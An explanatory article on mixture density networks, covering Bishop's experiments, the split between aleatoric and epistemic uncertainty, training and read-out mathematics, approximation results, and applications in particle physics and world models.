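# Mixture density networks, and why a single network cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty

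## What problem does a mixture density network solve?

A mixture density network (MDN) is a neural network that predicts a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, whereas an ordinary network predicts a single number. It outputs the weights, means and standard deviations of several Gaussians (bell curves), whose weighted sum is the predicted distribution. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) introduced the method for problems in which one input has several right answers. The distribution also gives a measure of how uncertain the prediction is, but researchers disagree about what kind of uncertainty that is.

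### Regression and the conditional average

Regression is the task of predicting a number y, the target, from an input x, which may be a long list of numbers. A neural network does this with a function f(x) that has many adjustable parameters, written together as θ. Training adjusts θ using examples of x paired with y, most commonly to minimize the average squared error, (f(x) − y)², over those examples.

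That rule settles what the network ends up predicting. Take one fixed x, and suppose that y varies from case to case there, with average m(x). Write f(x) − y as (f(x) − m(x)) + (m(x) − y), square it, and average over y. The cross term vanishes, because the deviations of y from its own average cancel out, and this remains:

average of (f(x) − y)² = (f(x) − m(x))² + variance of y at x

The network cannot change the variance, but the other term reaches its minimum, zero, when f(x) = m(x). So with enough data and a flexible enough network, training on squared error leads to the conditional average of the target, E[y|x], which Bishop and Bishop (2024), in *Deep Learning*, call the regression function. The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. This is also its weakness because, as Bishop pointed out in 1994, a squared-error fit gives the same result for a Gaussian as for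 any other distribution with the same mean and variance.

The average is often what one wants. If y is a true value plus a symmetric measurement error, averaging removes the error. But the average can be a poor prediction when the plausible values of y fall into separate groups. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*. A driver comes up behind another car with both sides open. Steering left and steering right are both reasonable, and records of human driving will contain both, but their average is to drive straight on toward the other car.

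Such cases are common in inverse problems. A forward problem, such as predicting symptoms from a disease, goes from cause to effect and usually has one answer. The inverse problem goes from effect back to cause and may have several answers, because different diseases may produce the same symptoms. Bishop's other examples include controlling industrial plant and analysing spectra, where different settings of the spectral lines can give the same observed spectrum.

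### Bishop's two experiments

For a case simple enough to draw on paper, Bishop used the curve

x = y + 0.3 sin(2πy) + ε

where ε is random noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. (Bishop writes t for y.) The data set had 1,000 points, with y stepping evenly from 0 to 1. Bishop first posed the forward problem, predicting x from y. A small network with 5 hidden units (the internal units between input and output), trained on squared error, followed the curve closely, and neither the starting weights nor the details of training made much difference.

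Bishop then swapped the variables in the same 1,000 points, so that the network had to predict y from x. The curve bends back on itself, so an x in the middle of the range can go with three different values of y. This time the squared-error network, which had 20 hidden units, fitted badly. The published curve was the best Bishop could get after some careful tuning, and many runs ended up much worse.

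More tuning would not have helped. At x = 0.35, the formula and its noise allow y to lie only between about 0.09 and 0.18 or between about 0.56 and 0.75. Even a perfect squared-error network with unlimited data would predict the conditional average, about 0.49, which is well inside the gap between those ranges and never occurs with this x.

Bishop trained an MDN on the same points, using a mixture of three Gaussians (called components), one for each branch of the curve. He reports 20 hidden units in the text but 5 in a figure caption, and the 2024 textbook's account of the experiment also gives 5. The network's outputs all vary smoothly with x, but the shape of the distribution can change completely because the network can raise or lower each component's mixing weight. At x = 0.2 and at x = 0.8, a single component had nearly all the weight, whereas at x = 0.5 the three had comparable weights.

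To get one prediction from the mixture, Bishop took the mean of the component with the largest weight. This prediction lay well within one of the branches at every x and jumped wherever a different component took over the largest weight. The MDN also gave a better conditional average than the squared-error network where y has only one value. Bishop explains that the ordinary network has to fit the whole data set with one curve, while the MDN can use a separate component for each branch.

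Bishop's account gives the MDN too much credit by treating the three peaks it produced at x = 0.5 as a correct picture of the density there. Without noise, the curve has three branches at that point, but noise of up to 0.1 fills the space between them, and the formula makes every y from about 0.15 to 0.85 equally likely. The peaks appear because the network approximates this flat stretch with three Gaussians. A component therefore need not correspond to anything in the data, even in the example that made the method well known.

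The other experiment used a robot arm that moves in a plane, with two links of lengths 0.8 and 0.2. The two joint angles determine the position of the hand, which is the forward problem. Controlling the arm requires solving the reverse problem of finding the angles that put the hand at a given position. Many positions have two solutions, one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down. Bishop drew 1,000 random pairs of angles for training and another 1,000 for testing, had each network predict angles from positions, and then computed where those angles would put the hand. This comparison of the two methods is fair because either solution counts as correct if the hand reaches the given position.

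| Network | Hidden units in the best version | Root-mean-square positioning error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on squared error | 20 | 0.0578 |
| MDN with two components | 10 | 0.0053 |

The arm is 1.0 long when fully stretched, so the ordinary network missed by nearly 6 percent of that length and the MDN by about half a percent. Bishop tried six sizes of ordinary network, from 5 to 30 hidden units, and all performed similarly. They failed because the average of an elbow-up solution and the matching elbow-down solution is always a straight elbow. Wherever both solutions existed, the network stretched the arm out and the hand landed on the outer edge of its reach. Errors were smaller, though still large, at positions with only one solution.

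Both problems suited the method because Bishop knew how many branches each one had and chose the number of components, K, to match. In practice nobody knows the right K in advance, as Bishop acknowledged, though on the curve five components did almost exactly as well as three.

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues had already used a loss function of the same form as Bishop's in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), but they used it to divide a task among several small "expert" networks. Another network, the gate, decided which expert should handle each case. Earlier systems had compared the target with a blend of all the experts' outputs, which led to solutions in which many experts worked on every case. The new loss made the experts compete, so each came to specialise. In a test on four vowels spoken by 75 people, the mixtures classified 90 percent of the test cases correctly, the same as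 ordinary networks, after about half as many passes through the training data.

Bishop called the two losses formally equivalent but interpreted the formula as a model of the full conditional density p(y|x), the distribution of y for a given x. The architectures also differ. Each expert in the 1991 system has its own parameters and a Gaussian of fixed width, and the 1991 paper mentions input-dependent widths only as something not yet tried. In an MDN, one network computes the weights, means and widths from shared hidden units.

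### Two kinds of uncertainty

A user who has p(y|x) can see how widely the prediction is spread, but a wide spread can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the target that remains however much data one collects with the same inputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin about to land heads or tails and the Swahili word "kichwa", which means either head or tail. Somebody who speaks no Swahili will give each answer the same 50 percent chance in both cases, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty only about the word.

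The uncertainty between the two elbow positions is aleatoric by this definition, although nothing about the arm is random. The input doesn't include which way the elbow was bent, so more examples with the same input wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

Users want to separate the two kinds of uncertainty because they call for different remedies. Bishop and Bishop give the example of a program that judges from a photograph whether a skin lesion is malignant. More photographs will improve it up to a point. After that, another kind of measurement, such as a biopsy, would help, because the photograph does not contain the answer. As a rule of thumb for spending a budget, *JUCAL* (2026) recommends labeling more samples if epistemic uncertainty dominates, and measuring more variables on each sample if aleatoric uncertainty dominates. If there are no promising variables to measure, the user has to accept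 the noise.

A steering model with high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty has probably met a situation with several acceptable steering angles, and it can take one of them. If its epistemic uncertainty is high instead, the model may never have seen a similar stretch of road, and Choi and colleagues would hand control to a more cautious program or alert the driver. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant, however, that an agent forced to decide at once may have no use for the distinction. It matters when the agent can wait, decline to answer or gather more information.

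The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. Once the clinic adds a biopsy, a program can learn some of what was noise to the photograph-only program. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that irreducible noise in one model can be structured, knowable variation in a richer one. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric therefore always depends on the chosen inputs and class of models.

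Collecting more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs an example with a hidden yes-or-no fact. No amount of data from the usual source carries any information about the fact, but a single observation at one input outside that source would reveal it. The uncertainty is still a lack of knowledge, since anybody who knew the fact would have none. The example therefore doesn't undermine that definition of epistemic uncertainty, but it is a good objection to the simple advice to "collect more data", which works only if the data come from the right place.

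The usual tool for measuring epistemic uncertainty in neural networks is the deep ensemble, which *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed for this purpose. The user trains several networks separately on the same task, starting from different random weights, and combines their predictions. The user takes disagreement between the networks as a sign that the data did not determine the answer.

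An MDN is a single network, however many Gaussians it outputs. Researchers disagree about whether such a network can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty or whether an ensemble is needed. El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023) briefly state in the related-work survey of *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* that the two "cannot be disentangled in MDNs". Six years earlier, Choi and colleagues had argued that one MDN, run once, is enough to model both.

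## How does the network produce a Gaussian mixture, and how is it trained?

An MDN differs from an ordinary regression network only in its output layer and its loss. The earlier layers can be of any kind that suits the input, such as a convolutional network for images or a recurrent network for time series (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026, *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*).

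### From the last hidden layer to a density

The last hidden layer holds a list of numbers computed from x. A linear layer turns them into raw outputs, which can be any real numbers. The parameters of a mixture are more restricted, because the weights must be positive and sum to one and the standard deviations must be positive. The network therefore passes its raw outputs through fixed functions. For a one-dimensional target, each component k has a raw weight a_k, a raw mean m_k and a raw scale s_k:

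π_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

μ_k = m_k

σ_k = exp(s_k)

The function that produces the weights is the softmax. The means need no restriction, so the network uses their raw values. The predicted density is the weighted sum of the K Gaussians:

p(y|x) = Σ_k π_k N(y; μ_k, σ_k²)

Here N(y; μ, σ²) is the height at y of a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

Suppose that for some x a network with two components gives raw weights 0.405 and 0, raw means −1 and 2, and raw scales 0 and −0.693. Then π = (0.6, 0.4), μ = (−1, 2) and σ = (1, 0.5). This mixture is the example from here on.

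Adding the same constant to every raw weight leaves the softmax unchanged. *Meta-State-Space Learning* (2023) uses this to avoid numerical overflow by subtracting the largest raw weight from all of them before taking exponentials.

Bishop chose the exponential for the standard deviations partly because it is never zero. But it can come arbitrarily close to zero, and it grows very fast when the raw scale s_k is large. Guilhoto and colleagues prefer the softplus function plus a small constant, σ_k = log(1 + exp(s_k)) + ε, which grows almost linearly for large s_k and never falls below ε.

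For a target with c dimensions, Bishop gave each component c means, one weight and one standard deviation shared by all the dimensions. A network with K components therefore has (c + 2)K outputs, compared with c for an ordinary network. The example needs six outputs, and Bishop's network for a robot arm, with two joint angles and two components, needed eight.

### Targets with several dimensions

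A shared standard deviation makes every component round, with the same spread in each direction. A diagonal covariance matrix gives each dimension its own standard deviation, so a component can be stretched along the axes. A full covariance matrix also allows tilted components, in which two dimensions of the target rise and fall together. The number of outputs grows accordingly:

| Form of each component | Outputs per component | c = 3 | c = 10 | c = 41 |
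|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared variance | c + 2 | 5 | 12 | 43 |
| Diagonal covariance | 2c + 1 | 7 | 21 | 83 |
| Full covariance | 1 + c + c(c + 1)/2 | 10 | 66 | 903 |

With full covariance matrices, the number of network outputs grows linearly with K but quadratically with c. A valid covariance matrix must also give a positive variance in every direction, and a network that outputs the matrix entries directly could violate this constraint. In *Training Mixture Density Networks with full covariance matrices*, Kruse (2020) instead has the network output a triangular matrix U for each component, with exponentials on its diagonal, and takes UᵀU as the inverse of the covariance matrix. This guarantees a valid covariance matrix and makes the log-determinant in the density formula easy to compute from the sum of the raw diagonal outputs. *Likelihood-free Inference with Mixture Density Network*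 (2022) adds that a triangular matrix requires fewer outputs than the whole inverse matrix.

In *Mixture Density Networks for Neutrino Reconstruction at Hadron Colliders*, Yang, Lee and Goh (2026) build the covariance matrix itself from a triangular matrix. They apply a softplus to the diagonal, shifted so that a raw output of zero gives 1, with a floor of 0.01.

Most implementations avoid the extra computation of full covariance matrices by assuming diagonal ones, according to Guilhoto and colleagues, whose own implementation does the same. *Learning Generalizable Neural Operators for Inverse Problems* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2025) also tested an MDN with diagonal covariance. Bishop argued that even round components can in principle build up any shape if there are enough of them. For instance, several round components placed along a sloping line make the dimensions of the target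 correlated. But a long, thin, tilted distribution may need many round components, while a single tilted component would be enough.

Another way to capture dependence is to predict the dimensions one at a time. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states*, split the density into a chain:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

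Each factor of the joint density is a one-dimensional mixture that takes the earlier dimensions as extra inputs. This method has been applied to 41 measurements of a moving worm. With c dimensions and K components per factor, the chain needs 3cK outputs, or 123K for the worm, against 903K with full covariance. But a user must draw samples one dimension at a time, and the joint density no longer consists of K Gaussians whose means and weights can be read off directly.

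### The loss

Training looks for the parameters θ under which the observed targets are most probable. The loss for one example is the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

E = −log Σ_k π_k N(y; μ_k, σ_k²)

The training program averages E over the examples. With a single component of fixed width, E is the squared error up to a scaling factor and a constant, so ordinary regression is a special case of an MDN.

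Suppose the observed target in the example is y = 1.5. The first Gaussian has height 0.0175 there, because y is 2.5 standard deviations from its mean, and the second has height 0.484. Multiplying these heights by the mixture weights gives 0.0105 and 0.1936. These sum to a density of 0.204, so the NLL is about 1.59. The NLL can be negative, because the density can exceed 1 where a component is narrow.

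Computing the sum directly is risky. In 32-bit arithmetic, the height of a Gaussian about 15 standard deviations from its mean rounds to zero. If that happens for every component, the program takes the logarithm of zero and training breaks down. The remedy is to work with logarithms throughout. Let r_k = log π_k + log N(y; μ_k, σ_k²), and let r_max be the largest of these. Then

log p(y|x) = r_max + log Σ_k exp(r_k − r_max)

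This is the log-sum-exp form. The largest term in the sum is now exp(0) = 1, so the sum cannot vanish or overflow. In the example, r = (−4.555, −1.642), and the formula gives −1.642 + log(1 + 0.054) = −1.589, as before. *Identifying parameter couplings and uncertainties of mixed-noise stochastic systems* (2026) uses the same form with full covariance matrices to keep training stable when the components lie far apart. The formula in Guilhoto and colleagues has a misprint, and the sign before the logarithm of the Gaussian should be a plus.

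In the NLL, the logarithm must stay outside the sum over components. For early training, Kruse suggests moving it inside and minimizing −Σ_k r_k, which he presents as a more robust upper bound on the NLL. It is not always an upper bound, because densities can exceed 1. With the logarithm inside, every component also has to fit every target on its own, so at the minimum all the means equal the conditional average and all the weights are equal. MDNs are meant to avoid this averaging, so training that starts this way needs to switch to the true NLL before the components become too similar.

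### Responsibilities and gradients

Once y is known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that component k produced it. This is the responsibility of the component:

γ_k = π_k N(y; μ_k, σ_k²) / Σ_j π_j N(y; μ_j, σ_j²)

In the example, the responsibilities are 0.0105/0.204 ≈ 0.05 for component 1 and 0.1936/0.204 ≈ 0.95 for component 2. Component 1 was more probable before the observation, with weight 0.6, but the observed value is much more likely under component 2.

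Responsibilities also control training. When a parameter of component k changes slightly, the NLL changes by γ_k times as much as it would if that component were the whole model. For the raw outputs, with the exponential as the function for σ, this leads to three gradients:

∂E/∂a_k = π_k − γ_k

∂E/∂μ_k = γ_k (μ_k − y) / σ_k²

∂E/∂s_k = γ_k (1 − (y − μ_k)² / σ_k²)

For a c-dimensional target with one shared variance, the 1 in the last formula becomes c and the squared difference becomes a squared distance. The example gives these values:

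| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Gradient for the raw weight | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| Gradient for the mean | −0.13 | 1.90 |
| Gradient for the log standard deviation | −0.27 | 0 |

Training moves each output in the direction opposite to its gradient. Each mixture weight moves toward its component's responsibility, so component 2 gains weight and component 1 loses it. Both means move toward the observed target, 1.5. The gradient for component 2's mean is about 15 times as large, although that mean is already much closer to the target, because component 2 has most of the responsibility and a smaller variance.

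A gradient descent step on the log standard deviation widens a component if the target lies more than one standard deviation from its mean, and narrows it if the target lies closer. Component 1 therefore widens a little. Component 2 keeps its width because the distance between 1.5 and 2 is exactly its standard deviation. Using a softplus changes the size of the gradient but not its sign.

If a training step could move the raw outputs directly by 0.1 times these gradients, the NLL for this example would fall from 1.59 to 1.23. In practice, the program passes the gradients back through the network and adjusts θ, which also alters the mixtures at other inputs. Bishop had to program the three formulas. Current software computes the gradients automatically, so a user writes only the loss, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) does with the PyTorch library. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad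 (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, replace these gradients with natural gradients, which account for how each parameter change alters the distribution.

### The optimum with unlimited data

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the gradients average to zero at every x when the loss is at its minimum. Bishop derived what this implies. Writing E[· | x] for an average over the true distribution of y at x:

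π_k = E[γ_k | x]

μ_k = E[γ_k y | x] / E[γ_k | x]

σ_k² = E[γ_k (y − μ_k)² | x] / E[γ_k | x]

Each mixture weight equals the component's average responsibility. Each mean is the average of the targets, weighted by the component's responsibility for them, and each variance is the average squared distance from that mean, weighted the same way. For a c-dimensional target, the average squared distance must also be divided by c to give the variance. Bishop's printed condition omits this factor, although it follows from his gradient.

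These conditions are circular, because the responsibilities depend on the parameters they determine, and more than one solution can satisfy them. Zero gradients therefore don't show that training has found the best mixture. Suppose that all K components are identical, each with the true conditional mean and variance. Each responsibility then equals the component's weight for every y, all three conditions hold, and the gradients are zero. But the mixture is a single Gaussian, which may describe the data very poorly.

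### The mean and variance of the mixture

The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the component means, μ̄ = Σ_k π_k μ_k. In the example it is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2.

To find the variance, imagine drawing y in two steps, by first picking a component k with probability π_k and then drawing y from its Gaussian. The distance of y from the overall mean splits into two parts:

y − μ̄ = (y − μ_k) + (μ_k − μ̄)

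Now square both sides and average. The cross term vanishes because y − μ_k averages to zero within each component. The rest is

Var(y|x) = Σ_k π_k σ_k² + Σ_k π_k (μ_k − μ̄)²

The sum that contains σ_k² is the within-component variance, the weighted average of the components' own variances. The sum that contains the means is the between-component variance, which measures how far apart the component means lie. In the example:

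within = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70

between = 0.6 × (−1.2)² + 0.4 × 1.8² = 0.864 + 1.296 = 2.16

The total variance is 2.86, a standard deviation of about 1.7. The derivation does not depend on whether the two parts correspond to different kinds of uncertainty. For a target with several dimensions, the formula has the same form, with covariance matrices in place of the variances.

Because the responsibilities sum to one, adding Bishop's conditions over the components gives Σ_k π_k μ_k = E[y|x], so the mixture has the correct mean. A similar sum shows that its total variance equals the true variance of y at x. Both results hold for any K, including K = 1, and even for the solution with identical components, where the between-component variance is zero. A correct mean and total variance are therefore no evidence that the mixture has the right shape.

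### Reading out a prediction

Many users need one value and not a whole density. There are several ways to get one, and in the example they disagree. The errors in this table assume that y really does follow the mixture:

| Read-out | Value | Density there | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the mixture | 0.2 | 0.12 | 2.86 |
| Mean of the most probable component | −1 | 0.24 | 4.30 |
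| Highest peak | 1.99 | 0.32 | 6.08 |
| One random sample | varies | varies | 5.72 |

The mixture's mean necessarily has the smallest average squared error. But it is misleading when the components are far apart, as is the prediction of a network trained on squared error.

On the curve, Bishop used the mean of the component with the largest weight (here component 1). This rule can fail when several components cover the same cluster. If one component has weight 0.4 and two overlapping components have 0.3 each, the rule picks the first, although the other two together hold 0.6 of the probability. Guilhoto and colleagues found this kind of overlap in a network with more components than it needed, where three components shared a branch.

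The value of y at which the density is highest has no exact formula. If the components barely overlap, a good approximation is the mean of the component with the largest π_k/σ_k^c. That ratio is 0.6 for component 1 and 0.8 for component 2, so the narrower component has the higher peak despite its smaller weight. The weakness of using the highest peak is that it can belong to a very narrow component containing hardly any probability. For example, a third component with weight 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01 would have a ratio of 1, higher than the other two. Bishop warned that sparse data can produce such artificially narrow components. The location of the highest peak can also change if the network predicts the logarithm of the target instead.

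The choice between the largest weight and the highest peak depends on how much error the user can accept. In the example, the target falls within 0.5 of the value 2 with probability 28 percent, and within 0.5 of −1 with probability 23 percent. If errors of up to 1 are acceptable, −1 becomes the slightly better choice, with 41 percent compared with 40 percent for 2.

The difference may be small in practice. Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on a three-component network that predicts the momentum of a neutrino, a particle that escapes the detector, in simulated collisions. To find the highest peak, they ran a numerical search from each component mean and kept the best result. Using the most probable component instead gave a 68th-percentile error that was no higher and a 95th-percentile error that was marginally higher. It was also 1.8 times as fast as even a one-step search when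 a graphics processor handled 512 cases at a time. If anything, the comparison favored the search, because they had chosen the network for its accuracy with that method.

Sampling requires no search. The program picks a component at random according to the weights and then draws from its Gaussian. A single sample is a poor best guess, with exactly twice the average squared error of the mean, but samples are useful for reproducing the variety of the targets. Yang and colleagues point out that if the predicted densities are right, one sample per collision should reproduce the overall distribution of neutrino momenta, while the modes may not. Matching the overall distribution is only weak evidence, though, that the predictions are accurate in individual cases.

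### What a mixture can approximate

Bishop stated that an MDN with enough components and enough hidden units can approximate any conditional density as closely as desired. *Approximations of conditional probability density functions in Lebesgue spaces* (2020) proves a precise version of this claim for mixtures with softmax weights, provided the inputs and targets are bounded and the density is continuous. It shows that there is a sequence of such mixtures whose error, averaged over all x and y, approaches zero as the number of components K grows.

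The proof constructs the mixture by dividing the input space into small boxes and treating the density as constant in x within each box. Each box has a group of components that approximates the density there, and the softmax weights switch on the right group for each input. Only the weights depend on x, while the components stay fixed. An MDN can also vary its components with x, so it can do at least as well.

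The theorem guarantees little in practice. With ten boxes along each axis, the construction needs ten billion boxes for a ten-dimensional input, each with its own components. An MDN may need far fewer components, but the theorem doesn't specify how many a particular problem requires. The error can also be large in small regions even when the average error is small. As stated, the theorem doesn't cover Bishop's curve, because noise with a sharp cut-off makes the density discontinuous. Most importantly, the theorem shows only that a good mixture exists, not that training will find one or that the available data would be sufficient.

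### How fast the error falls

Results about the speed of learning need stronger assumptions. They usually measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the amount by which the expected NLL exceeds the lowest value any model could reach. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) describes a theorem by Norets that the KL divergence goes to zero as K grows, for densities with bounded support and under weak conditions. But explicit rates rely on assumptions that *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) calls "fairly restrictive".

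Ghosh and Barnett (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks vs. Mixture Density Networks*, give such a rate. Let f* be the true density, f̂ the trained MDN, W the width of the network, d the number of input dimensions and N the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

KL(f* ‖ f̂) ≤ A·K·W^(−2s/d) + B·√((C + log(1/δ)) / N)

A and B are unspecified constants, and C measures the complexity of the network. The number s describes how smoothly the true weights, means and standard deviations vary with x, and s = 1 means that none of them changes faster than some fixed rate.

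The term with W in the bound is the error that remains because the network is too small. For s = 1 and a single input, making the network ten times as wide makes this error 100 times smaller. With ten inputs, the same increase makes it only about 1.6 times smaller. The term with N is the error from limited data, which halves when the number of examples quadruples, if the network stays the same.

The assumptions are strong:

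- The true density is itself a Gaussian mixture, with no more components than the MDN has.
- Its weights never come close to zero, and its standard deviations stay between fixed limits.
- The examples are independent of one another.
- Training finds the network with the lowest average NLL in the whole class.

The condition on the weights excludes problems in which a branch appears or disappears as x changes, as happens in both of Bishop's experiments. The assumption about training also excludes the failures that occur with MDNs in practice.

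The proof also has gaps. Ghosh and Barnett split the total KL divergence into a sum of KL divergences between successive approximations, but KL divergences don't add up like this. Comparing expected log-likelihoods instead easily fixes this step. They also treat the logarithm of the density as bounded, which is false when y can be any real number, so the argument needs a limit on y or a separate treatment of extreme values. The bound is best taken as a plausible account of how the error depends on width, dimension and data under favorable conditions.

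It also does not support their conclusion that MDNs converge faster than Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their parameters instead of a single set of values. Their bound for the Bayesian network has the same part for network size, but its remaining part shrinks like 1/N if the mismatch between the initial and fitted parameter distributions stays fixed, which is faster than the 1/√N in the MDN bound. Both bounds are also only upper limits, so the network with the lower bound need not have the smaller error.

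## Where have mixture density networks been used, and how well have they done?

Approximation theorems are little help in predicting how well an MDN will do on a particular task, so its record in applications matters more. MDNs have a good record when they predict a few numbers at once, but a much weaker one when they predict a hundred.

Recent studies mostly compare mixture density networks with models that build a distribution by transforming random noise. A normalizing flow passes draws from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, through a chain of invertible functions. In flow matching, a network learns the velocity at which such draws should move to end up distributed like the data. A diffusion model learns to generate data by starting from noise and removing it in small steps.

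### Inverse problems with several answers

When a pair of top quarks decays in a particle collider, one of the products can be an undetected neutrino. Physicists can infer its momentum across the beam from everything they do detect, because momentum in that direction has to balance. They can't do this for its momentum along the beam, but they know the mass of the W boson that produced the neutrino. This gives them a quadratic equation for the missing component, which can have two solutions.

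Yang and colleagues compared their MDN for this problem with ν-Flows, an earlier normalizing flow for the same task. The public data set has 585,600 simulated collisions for training and validation and 94,293 for testing. They trained each method ten times from different random starts. The table gives the error in momentum that 68 percent and 95 percent of test collisions stayed below:

| Method | 68th percentile (GeV) | 95th percentile (GeV) |
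|---|---|---|
| MDN with three components | 60.8 | 236.2 |
| ν-Flows | 63.8 | 251.3 |
| Quadratic equation, smaller solution | 81.2 | 297.1 |

The MDN's errors were 5 to 6 percent lower than those of ν-Flows, a difference several times larger than the variation between runs. It was 2 to 8.5 times as fast, depending on the hardware and on how many collisions it processed together. Part of that speed advantage arose because the MDN used the mean of its most probable component as its single answer, whereas ν-Flows drew 256 samples and kept the one with the highest density.

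The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture, because the MDN encoded the collision data with a Transformer and ν-Flows used a different encoder. It also measured the accuracy of single guesses, not the quality of the full densities. It is still good evidence that a small mixture can perform about as well as a flow on a three-dimensional target.

Yang and colleagues found no meaningful gain from using more than three components, although an equation with two solutions suggests using two. The 68th-percentile error on the validation data was 61.7 GeV with two components, 61.0 with three, and between 60.5 and 60.8 with four to eight. They suggest that the third component helps to describe measurement error and places where the two branches overlap.

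The ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider also uses MDNs routinely. It previously used ten neural networks to count the particles in each cluster of pixel-detector signals and locate their hits. Three MDNs replaced them for the collider's third run, and the distribution of position errors became narrower and more symmetric.

A density output can be useful even when it doesn't represent several possible answers. ANTARES, a neutrino telescope on the seabed off Toulon until 2022, had 12 vertical lines of light sensors. Low-energy neutrinos often registered on only one line, which made their direction hard to determine. Albert, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Framework for Enhanced Neutrino Reconstruction of Single-line Events*, trained networks for these events with a single Gaussian (K = 1) for each predicted quantity. For neutrinos that leave a track, the mean error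 in the zenith angle, measured from the vertical, was 7.4°, compared with 15.5° for the standard fit.

The Gaussian outputs did not cause that improvement. Albert and colleagues report the error after each design change, and it stayed at 10.5° when they replaced single values with Gaussians. The later gains came from convolutional layers and from centering the input images. The Gaussians gave the team a way to discard unreliable events. The mean error was 3.7° in the half of the events with the smallest predicted σ, compared with 9.7° in the best half of the standard fits, chosen by their own quality measure. When the team looked for neutrinos from a distant galaxy after an alert from another telescope, they kept only events with a predicted angular uncertainty of at most 21°.

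Thorpe and colleagues used an MDN as one of several methods for six harder inverse problems, and it did badly. In one of the problems, the network has to recover the starting state of a wave that obeys Burgers' equation, which smooths out differences over time, from its state at a later moment. The unknown in each problem is a whole function, represented by 100 coefficients, and the MDN predicted these with diagonal covariance matrices. Several answers may be right, so the researchers passed each model's answers through a separate forward network and compared the result with the observation. These are the relative errors of the MDN, a normalizing flow, a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which decodes answers from random hidden variables, and an ordinary network trained on squared error:

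| Problem | MDN | Flow | VAE | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation | 0.328 | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.047 |
| Flow through a porous medium | 0.350 | 0.156 | 0.097 | 0.056 |
| Vibrating plate | 0.510 | 0.155 | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Stretched elastic plate | 0.093 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.056 |
| Wave scattering | 0.270 | 0.267 | 0.072 | 0.266 |
| Seismic imaging | 0.854 | 0.252 | 0.209 | 0.207 |

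The comparison also included a fourth probabilistic model, an invertible network. Of the four, the MDN had the highest error on every problem except the stretched plate, although wave scattering was nearly a tie. The VAE's reported value of 0.072 for wave scattering is probably a mistake, because the paper's mean squared errors on that problem are about the same for all four models.

The measure is somewhat unfair to the MDN. In the Burgers' equation problem, very different starting states lead to nearly the same observation, so the ordinary network had the lowest error of the models in the table even though it returned roughly the average of the possible starting states. The measure therefore doesn't reward a model for finding other possible starting states, and it penalizes scatter in the model's samples. The VAE also collapsed to an average on this problem, and its training, unlike the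 MDN's, included a term for agreement with the forward model.

But the flow did produce varied answers to Burgers' equation, with about a quarter of the MDN's error, so the measure can't explain the whole gap. The MDN's diagonal covariance matrices are a likely cause, because they let a sample combine coefficients that never occur together in a real solution. Full covariance matrices would need 5,151 outputs per component.

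### Sequences sampled one step at a time

An MDN can generate a sequence by predicting a density for the next item, drawing a sample from it, and using that sample as the next input. Graves generated handwriting this way in 2013, using a mixture of 20 Gaussians to predict each pen movement, and Ha and Eck applied the method to sketches in 2017. Zen and Senior used MDNs for speech synthesis in 2014, to predict the acoustic features of each short stretch of sound.

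In their 2018 world model, Ha and Schmidhuber used a recurrent MDN with five components to predict a compressed version of a video game's next frame. In one experiment, they trained a player entirely inside the predicted game, then tested it in the real one. The aim was to survive fireballs for as long as possible. They could make the samples more or less random than the predicted density. With almost no randomness, the player survived about 2,090 time steps in the predicted game but only about 190 in the real one, roughly the same as random play. The monsters in the predicted game had failed to fire, so the player had learned nothing useful. When the samples were slightly more random than the density, the player survived about 920 steps in the predicted game and 1,090 in the real one.

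Later systems have largely used other outputs instead of mixture densities. The world models DreamerV2 (2020) and DreamerV3 (2023) predict discrete codes, and DIAMOND (2024) generates game frames with a diffusion model. Speech synthesis has moved toward diffusion models and toward language models that predict discrete audio codes.

Recurrent MDNs can still work well on small systems. Guilhoto and colleagues tested one on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solution circles two lobes and is chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to very different paths. The networks learned from noisy measurements to predict the change over a short time step, and then ran for many steps on their own predictions. The researchers compared the points each network visited with those of the true system, using a distance between distributions called the maximum mean discrepancy:

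| Network | Components | Distance from the true distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on squared error | none | 0.0225 |
| MDN | 9 | 0.00081 |
| Recurrent MDN | 8 | 0.00038 |

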